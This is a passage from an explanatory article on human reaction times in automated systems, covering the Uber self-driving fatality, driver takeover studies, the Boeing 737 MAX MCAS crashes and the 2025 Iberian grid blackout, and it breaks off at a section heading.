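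Sources also disagree on when she looked up. The NTSB put it at about one second before impact, while a police report described in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash* (Sperling, 2018) put it at half a second. She turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert sounded, faster than people normally respond to a sound. She was probably responding to the sight of Herzberg, and the alert made no difference.

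An attentive operator would probably have done better. Nothing blocked the view, the street lighting was adequate, and the NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the bend in the road, since drivers in a bend tend to watch their own lane. Two seconds is little time for someone who has to decide whether the software has already detected the pedestrian, but even a late response would have reduced the speed of the impact.

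One criticism of Uber is that it removed the second operator from its cars five months before the crash. Until then, one person watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to one person and could run more cars. If a second person had also looked away 34% of the time, at moments unrelated to the first person's, both would have been looking away only 12% of the time. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television. The 12% figure overstates the benefit, however, because the second operator had a laptop to attend to.

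Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained nine. It usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so more operators probably broke them. It never disciplined Vasquez, and gave her an award for her performance in late 2017.

Uber could have expected this loss of attention. Mackworth's observers missed more signals within half an hour even though they were trying to watch, and the NTSB cites later research showing that people detect failures less well when an automated system rarely fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the automation on. When she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap, nothing happened, and each uneventful glance made the next one seem safer. Drivers can still resist looking away, and many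 leave their phones alone. Unlike Mackworth's observers, Vasquez chose to divert her attention by streaming a show.

Both explanations are correct, because a change in either the operator's behaviour or the company's would probably have saved Herzberg. The operator's behaviour matters most to a court judging one person's conduct on one evening, but a company has to plan for everyone it employs. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. If their operators looked away only 5% of the time, an average of two cars would be unsupervised at any moment when all 40 were on the road.

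When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also cut the cars' maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed, the same distance would have allowed about 9 seconds instead of 4.2, even with no improvement in the operator or the software.

### The prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

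The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that, with nobody else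 in the car, such a crash was bound to happen eventually.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash as an example of how people assign blame when automation fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Elish finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island, where early headlines blamed human error and the control room's design got less attention.

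Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after long inquiries had blamed the manufacturer. She expects operators to get the blame mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have examined the system.

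The argument fits Vasquez only in part. Elish's definition covers people who had limited control over the system, and Vasquez had a working brake, a clear view and probably enough time. But she had no control over the missing alert, the disabled Volvo brakes or the decision to leave her alone in the car. The criminal case left out these failures by Uber, while most of the NTSB's findings concerned Uber and the regulators. Prosecuting an operator for watching television is defensible, but it does not make the next operator more attentive.

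*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Uber gave her a more ordinary but harder task, which was to stay focused for hours while watching a car that usually drove well. Google had tried to design cars that would hand the most difficult situations to a person, but according to Elish it gave up because it did not think it could solve the handover problem.

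### How long drivers take to take over

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that its automation was switching off, and Vasquez took manual control three seconds later. If the same signal had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, and Vasquez had again responded in three seconds, she would have been in control 2.6 seconds before the impact, probably early enough to stop. But one response is weak evidence of how quickly she would have reacted, and taking the wheel on an ordinary stretch of road is easier than understanding an emergency.

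Researchers have measured takeover time in many experiments, mostly in driving simulators, counting from the request to take control or the event that requires it. Unlike in Uber's arrangement, the car in these experiments usually warns the driver when to take over, and the driver may look away until then.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, tested 32 people in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway while they did a visual task, then warned them of an obstacle in their lane five or seven seconds before they would reach it. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse, checking their surroundings less before changing lanes and relying more on the brakes.

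Response time therefore depends on how much time the driver has, so a designer cannot simply subtract a fixed response time from the time available. Drivers given two more seconds use some of that time to look around, which makes their first action later but better. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver was rushed.

Drivers take much longer to take over when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control, with no deadline. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. They also reviewed earlier experiments, in which drivers had 6.4 seconds of warning on average and took about 3 to respond. They criticised designers for using averages,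 because a car has to be safe for its slowest drivers too.

Under the lognormal model from the train example, with a median of 6.1 seconds and the same spread of 0.5, about 16% of drivers would take longer than ten seconds. The spread is an assumption, and many of the slow drivers would respond faster in a real emergency.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only as a light. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Takeover times also varied more when the average was longer, so conditions that delay the typical driver delay the slowest drivers even more.

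Drivers who had already been through one takeover in an experiment responded faster the next time. Participants in a takeover study also have good reason to expect one. Average response times in the laboratory are therefore probably shorter than those on real roads, where a driver's first serious takeover may come after months of uneventful trips.

### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

A driver's first action shows that she has responded, but not that she is driving well. Vasquez turned the wheel just before the impact and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. The car came to rest 58 metres further on.

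Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured this recovery in *Transition to Manual*. The automation in their simulator switched off either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, during which a car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre. After roughly the first ten seconds, drivers who could predict the handover steered more steadily than the others, and they also kept their eyes on the road more consistently.

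A driver who steers poorly for 40 seconds after taking over still has some control of the car. On an empty, straight road, a little weaving does no harm, and she can brake for an obstacle long before her steering has settled. A handover just before a bend or in heavy traffic is much more dangerous.

Drivers can also put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. In *Is Take-over Time All That Matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) had 79 drivers write an email, read the news, watch a video or do nothing before a takeover. The tasks barely affected how soon drivers had their hands on the wheel, but distracted drivers were then worse at keeping their lane. A car that treated hands on the wheel as proof of readiness would have given control to distracted drivers almost as soon as to attentive ones.

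The experiments suggest that a driver may need around three seconds to act in an emergency, and half a minute or more to drive as steadily as usual. When designers know that the automation will soon reach its limit, such as at the end of a motorway, they should plan for the longer time. If a pedestrian appears five seconds ahead, the car has to brake by itself, because neither the driver nor a longer warning is a reliable solution.

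### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020, makes a similar distinction. It covers cars that stay in their lane and keep their distance from other traffic without the driver watching. Such a car may drive itself only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which rules out a street like the one in Tempe. A 2022 amendment raised the regulation's speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

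When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand", a warning that must intensify within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre may start sooner after a severe failure. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

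At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at that rate of braking. To give the driver the full ten seconds, a manufacturer therefore has to build a car that can drive safely for about half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over.

Ten seconds is too short for some of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, and far too short for steering to settle. The regulation makes a slow response less dangerous because the car stops if the driver doesn't respond. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, particularly at night, but it is much safer than one with its automation off and nobody driving.

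Under Regulation 157, a driver's hand on the wheel can end a transition demand only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, unless the driver deliberately overrides the system by steering or braking. This addresses a weakness that NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* identifies in cars with partial automation, most of which judge attention from the driver's contact with the steering wheel. The NTSB considers that method inadequate and notes that the US has no performance standard for monitoring drivers. Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver remains available, which means the driver may look away from the road but may not fall asleep or leave the seat.

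If a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. Uber's software alerted the operator early when the car was about to leave the mapped area, and slowed the car if the operator did not respond, much as the regulation requires. But for an imminent collision, when the operator had the least time, Uber relied on her to act.

A UN regulation on automated driving systems followed in 2026, extending beyond motorway lane keeping to cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It relies heavily on the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. In those cars, no driver can respond to a transition demand, so the system has to reach a safe state itself, even if it can ask a remote person for advice.

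## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: the assumed pilot reaction time

Uber relied on its test operators to prevent a collision within seconds, and Boeing relied similarly on airline pilots when it developed the 737 MAX. A flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) could push the nose down by mistake, and Boeing assumed that pilots would counter the movement within about four seconds. On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 countered it more than 20 times before crashing into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the motor that MCAS used, 38 seconds after the first movement, but still crashed three minutes later. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard the two aircraft.

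### How MCAS moved the stabilizer

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing called the stabilizer. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels, called elevators, on the stabilizer's rear edge. They can also tilt the whole stabilizer, which they call trimming, so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. On the 737, an electric motor tilts it when a pilot presses switches on the control wheel, and a hand-turned trim wheel is the backup. If the stabilizer is far out of position, a pilot has to pull very hard just to fly level.

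The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by tilting the stabilizer to push the nose down. It activated only in manual flight, with the flaps (panels that extend from the wings at low speed) retracted, and when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

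Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to lower speeds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Moving the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees took nine or ten seconds.

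Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with their trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, explains that Boeing expected pilots to bring the aircraft fully back into trim each time. On the Ethiopian flight, the first activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in nine seconds. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches moved it only about 0.2 degrees a second, so undoing a full activation took about 12 seconds, longer than the activation itself. If a pilot trimmed for less time, the next activation began with the nose already too low.

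On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the motor from trimming the nose down by pulling back on the column, which is an instinctive reaction. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active. Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back.

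### Where the four seconds came from

The assumption came partly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces by retrimming. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would follow the memorised emergency procedure. It made the same assumptions for all its models. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* puts the assumed response time at about four seconds.

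Because Boeing expected pilots to correct an unintended MCAS activation almost immediately, it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The House committee found that this rating was too low to require a backup such as a second sensor. By contrast, nuclear engineers working under a 30-minute rule do not rely on operators to take the right action within the first 30 minutes.

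Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots could feel the column getting heavier and see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the tests measured how pilots responded to the movement alone, without the other alerts that a real crew would get from the same failure.

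In a 2012 test, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", according to Fortune's (2020) report on the House investigation. That November, one employee wrote to another that "the reaction time was long." If ten seconds were the median for airline pilots, with the same lognormal spread of 0.5 as in the train example, only about 3% would respond within four seconds. One pilot's result is a weak basis for a median, but a test pilot is unlikely to be slower than most airline pilots, and the test took place before Boeing more than quadrupled the movement MCAS could command. According to AirlineGeeks, Boeing has since acknowledged that it expected pilots to respond faster than they had in testing.

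### The crew that stopped it

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults in the aircraft's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 20 degrees too high, and nobody detected the error before the plane left for Jakarta that evening.

The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the crew countered it several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself.

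The captain then used the two cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again. This quickly tested his diagnosis, a step Knight Capital's technicians had failed to take. The crew flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel for trim.

"Several" activations imply a much longer delay than four seconds. On the same aircraft the next morning, activations came about every 15 seconds. At that pace, even three would mean that this crew needed around 45 seconds to find the right response. They also had an extra pilot travelling in the cockpit, which few crews have. A third pilot has no controls to hold or checklist to read, and can watch the instruments and the trim wheel while the other two fly. At Three Mile Island, too, people who had not been struggling with the problem were better placed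 to question the first explanation.

The crew's success did not help the next crew. In the aircraft's log, the earlier crew reported the disagreeing displays and a warning light for the system that adjusts the column's resistance. They left out the continuous stick shaker and the procedure that had stopped the stabilizer, according to the Indonesian finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. with the faulty sensor still in place.

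### Lion Air 610: more than 20 corrections

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and within 40 seconds the first officer reported that the speed displays disagreed, then that the altitude displays did too. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen.

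The captain thought the problem was unreliable airspeed, a reasonable reading of the first alerts. About a minute after take-off, he asked the first officer for the memorised steps for that fault. When he later asked for the full checklist, the first officer needed more than a minute to find it.

MCAS first activated two minutes after take-off, when the flaps finished retracting. The crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS for more than two minutes, although they had no way of knowing that the flaps had stopped it. They then retracted the flaps again, and the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the decision.

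Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times. Each time the captain used his trim switches to bring the nose back up, while the first officer read the airspeed checklist and answered air traffic controllers, who gave the flight six new headings. The captain's first correction had come 11 seconds after the stabilizer started moving, but he became faster. These 21 activations lasted an average of 4.6 seconds, usually ending because he interrupted them. Boeing's four-second assumption was therefore close to realistic for a pilot who already expected the movement. Drivers in takeover experiments also respond faster the second time.

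Each correction worked, so the captain had little reason to look for another response. The procedure he needed was for a "runaway stabilizer", which Boeing expected pilots to recognise from continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped when he pressed the switches. The speed trim system, another automatic function, also moves the stabilizer and its wheel in normal flight, most often during take-off and climb, so a wheel turning by itself is not a clear sign of a fault.

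The captain then asked the first officer to fly. The first officer had spent the previous minutes on the checklist and the radio, and he trimmed much less than the captain had. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to a controller, answered that it was OK. The recording ended about 20 seconds later.

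The crew had more than nine minutes between the first activation and the crash and could have reached the cutout switches at any time. Their physical responses were fast enough for most of the flight, but they never recognised what they were responding to.

### Ethiopian 302: the right switches and a wheel that would not turn

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots. If a faulty angle-of-attack reading led to repeated nose-down trim, they had to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Other regulators, including Ethiopia's, also required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions, but without formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

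Four months later, flight 302's left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off from Addis Ababa, while the right showed about 15. The NTSB thinks a bird most likely knocked off the sensor's vane. The captain's stick shaker started, his speed and altitude readings dropped below the first officer's, and an anti-ice caution light came on. The crew engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute. MCAS activated a few seconds later. This timeline comes from the Ethiopian investigators' final report, the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

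| Minutes and seconds after MCAS started | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The stabilizer starts moving from 4.6 to 2.1 units (a unit is one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down) |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again, with a spoken "Don't sink" warning and "PULL UP" on the displays |
| 0:28 | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds, which returns the stabilizer to 2.3 |
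| 0:38 | The crew set the cutout switches after the first officer suggests it |
| 0:43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabilizer does not move |
| 1:21 | The speed passes the aircraft's limit of 340 knots (630 km/h), and another alarm starts |
| 1:56 | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 3:11 | The crew have turned the motor back on and trim nose-up twice, briefly |
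| 3:21 | MCAS activates a fourth time and moves the stabilizer to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recordings end |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still unsafe because the stabilizer remained more than two units below where it was before MCAS started. The crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes.

The cutout had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. Either switch cut all power to the motor, a change from earlier 737s according to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. The pilots could then trim only with the hand wheel, and AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes both of them straining to turn it.

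The wheel was so hard to turn because air was pressing on the tail. For a surface at a given angle, this force grows with the square of the speed. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the force nearly doubled as the aircraft accelerated from 267 knots when MCAS first activated to about 367 knots before the crew restored the motor. Pulling on the column made the wheel even harder to turn, because the raised elevators pushed the stabilizer against the direction the crew wanted. Relaxing their pull would have eased the load, but the nose would have dropped.

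The forum thread *Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashes between Addis Ababa and Nairobi* quotes an analysis in which the aviation site Leeham News warned that the wheel could be impossible to move at those speeds if the crew cut the power with the stabilizer even slightly out of trim. A forum repost is weak evidence that a slight mistrim would be enough, but the warning fits what happened to flight 302.

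According to AIN (2022), the NTSB argued that the crew could have avoided this trap by using electric trim properly, in line with the instructions, which would have kept the column forces manageable even after the cutout. At the recorded rate, about 11 more seconds on the switches would have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units. The captain had time to do this because MCAS could not resume while he held the switches down. But he would have had to resist cutting the trim power at once, while the column shook and the displays showed commands to pull up.

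Turning the motor back on went against the instructions, but it was the only quick way left to move the stabilizer. The crew made two brief inputs, and MCAS started again about five seconds after they let go.

### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Those who emphasise the pilots' role have strong evidence. An earlier crew had landed the Lion Air aircraft safely with the same fault. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB said that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed the Ethiopian crew to recover. According to Flightradar24, it wanted the official cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its pilots. Indonesian investigators found piloting weaknesses on Lion Air flight 610 that instructors had seen before. The first officer's training records mention difficulty controlling the aircraft manually and a tendency to fixate.

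But experience does not fully explain the results. The Ethiopian first officer, who suggested the cutout switches, had only 361 flying hours. Training also had gaps for every crew. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian finding that pilots moving to the MAX did not practise the runaway-stabilizer procedure again, and that no cockpit indication linked the nose-down movement directly to that procedure. Investigators therefore considered it inappropriate to rely on pilots remembering it.

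The NTSB's 2019 report is the strongest evidence against blaming the crews alone. It found that the pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. If 90% of crews would have responded as assumed, all three crews would fail to do so about once in 1,000 times. The true odds are less extreme because the flights were not a random sample, since two of them crashed. The previous Lion Air crew survived, but they also responded slowly, so their flight doesn't support Boeing's assumption.

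The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A well-prepared crew could have saved flight 302, but Boeing still had no good evidence that ordinary crews would do so reliably. Certification has to depend on how ordinary crews respond, because a manufacturer cannot choose who will be flying when a sensor fails. Better training would have helped, especially practice with all the alerts at once, but it would not have justified letting an automated system repeatedly push the nose down based on one sensor.

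### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS no longer activates if the sensors disagree. It also moves the stabilizer only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome that movement by pulling back on the column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

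Comparing the sensors prevents the failure that caused both crashes, although it would not catch an error that affected both sensors equally. The limit on repeated activation protects against the effects of a slow response. Under the old design, every late or incomplete correction could leave the aircraft further out of trim. Now a pilot who takes 15 seconds to respond faces the same single movement as one who takes four.

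Changing how manufacturers estimate pilot response is harder. An FAA office reviewed MCAS after the first crash. Its draft report found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but it implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the second crash happened before the FAA had finished the report. The House committee concluded that the rules needed repair because an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice.

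The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked that Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and write them into its regulations. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. The remaining recommendations concerned cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. Limiting the number of alarms, as control-room standards do, would not have been enough, because most of the alerts were the expected results of one bad reading and none identified it.

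In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots prioritise their actions. Designs already awaiting approval had a two-year deadline. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX were still uncertified in December 2022, when Congress exempted them. In exchange, Boeing must give the MAX fleet an additional check on its angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

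## The Iberian blackout, 2025: a grid control room overtaken by rising voltage

The crew of Ethiopian flight 302 stopped MCAS with a measure that left them unable to trim the aircraft. On 28 April 2025, Spanish grid controllers also took steps that had a harmful side effect. They spent much of half an hour calming surges of power between Spain and the rest of Europe, and in doing so raised the grid's voltage. At 12:32 p.m. the voltage began to climb again. Less than 90 seconds later, mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity.

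An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the blackout was the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose.

### Why losing a generator can raise the voltage

Grid controllers watch both frequency and voltage. Frequency is normally about 50 cycles a second throughout continental Europe, and it drops when customers use more power than generators supply. Voltage differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line absorbs reactive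 power when it is heavily loaded and supplies it when it is lightly loaded. Controllers can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a plant absorbs 20 units for every 100 megawatts (MW) it generates. If it cuts its output from 100 MW to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 units, even if the voltage is already too high. If it disconnects, it absorbs none. The lines that carried its power then carry less, so they supply more reactive power, and the voltage rises until the next plant disconnects. Each plant disconnects automatically to protect its own equipment, but on 28 April these disconnections together brought down the grid.

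### Half an hour of countermeasures

The times below up to 12:28 come from the Spanish government's committee of inquiry, and the later ones from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage start to oscillate and continue for 4 minutes 42 seconds |
| 12:04 to 12:05 | Controllers disconnect four shunt reactors because voltage is low |
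| 12:07 | They connect more lines and reduce exports to France |
| 12:16 | The oscillation returns |
| 12:17 to 12:24 | Controllers disconnect four more reactors |
| 12:19 | A slower oscillation starts and lasts 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 12:22 | Voltage starts to rise across the grid |
| 12:26 | Controllers call up a gas plant, which can be ready at 14:00 |
| 12:26 to 12:28 | They connect five reactors |
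| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts its final rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
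| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the grid collapses |

In an oscillation, groups of generators speed up and slow down against each other, like weights joined by springs, and power surges between them. The first oscillation on 28 April repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and the second, slower one about every five seconds. Spanish and French controllers followed an agreed procedure, which worked both times. They connected more lines to tie the regions together more tightly and sent less power from one country to the other.

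Lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own report, adds that the reductions fell mainly on solar plants in the south, because those plants made the cheapest offers to cut output. As the plants generated less, they also absorbed less reactive power. Red Eléctrica acknowledges that all these measures tended to raise voltage, but it gives priority to stopping oscillations.

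Disconnecting reactors added to the problem. The oscillations had pulled voltage down to about 375 kilovolts (kV) in places, below the grid's nominal 400 kV, so controllers disconnected eight reactors to raise it. They disconnected the last two at 12:24, two minutes after the voltage had started to rise, perhaps because they had decided to do so during the second oscillation. By 12:28 they had reconnected three of the eight and connected two others, but five of the eight were still off when the voltage was already well above its earlier level.

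Bialek (2026) says in *Iberian blackout* that overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability directly caused the blackout. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, concluded that the countermeasures had treated the symptoms rather than the cause, since the oscillations kept coming back. Red Eléctrica later traced the first oscillation to a single solar plant in Badajoz province that was generating about 250 MW, and thought a fault in the plant's internal controls had probably caused it. If controllers had been able to locate the source at 12:03, they might have dealt with that one plant without changing exports.

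### Fifty-seven seconds

Controllers had 57 seconds from the start of the final voltage rise at 12:32:00 to the first large disconnection near Granada. The Badajoz plants disconnected 19 seconds later, and within another three seconds the grid was collapsing. Any intervention after 12:33:16 would almost certainly have come too late.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the panel's findings, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Controllers had no time to connect the rest because each manual switching operation needs "processing time". The briefing does not say how much, but the government's log allows a rough estimate. Controllers began disconnecting reactors within a minute or two of the first oscillation, and began connecting them about four minutes after the voltage began to rise.

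If a typical order takes two minutes from the first sign of trouble to a reactor taking effect, with the lognormal spread of 0.5 used for the driverless train, only about 7% of orders would take effect within 57 seconds. For 95% of orders to take effect in that time, the typical order would have to take 25 seconds. Even then, one reactor would probably not have been enough. Two minutes may also be optimistic, since according to the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), grid operators may act within a few minutes in fairly familiar events but can need 15 to 30 minutes in new ones.

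Controllers also got little warning from their voltage readings. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV on its transmission side when overvoltage protection disconnected it. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, so a controller who read this figure correctly would have seen nothing wrong. Voltage inside a plant's own network can be higher relative to its limit than voltage on the transmission grid. The panel also found that some plants had set their protection to trip too early.

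Even correct settings left almost no margin, because Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids below 420 kV. Under ENTSO-E's incident scale, as reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), high voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain stayed above 440 kV for 16 seconds before the grid failed, so no violation was recorded there.

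Controllers might have used the ten minutes after 12:22 better, but the evidence on what they could see is mixed. The government committee says voltages were between 410 and 420 kV at 12:30 and falling, while Red Eléctrica says they were still rising. If they were falling, controllers had good reason to wait, because two oscillations had already driven voltage too low that half-hour. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), controllers also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were providing. Without it, they could not see how little protection they had left against a further voltage rise.

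The gas plant could not have helped in time because it needed 90 minutes to start, even though it was still warm from running that morning. Between 11:04 and 11:09, voltage had risen by about 30 kV in some places and railway transformers in Zaragoza province had disconnected, which Red Eléctrica regards as a prelude to the blackout. Even if controllers had called up a plant at 11:09 and it had needed the same 90 minutes, it would have joined the grid at 12:39, six minutes after the blackout.

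### Slow manual controls and weak automatic ones

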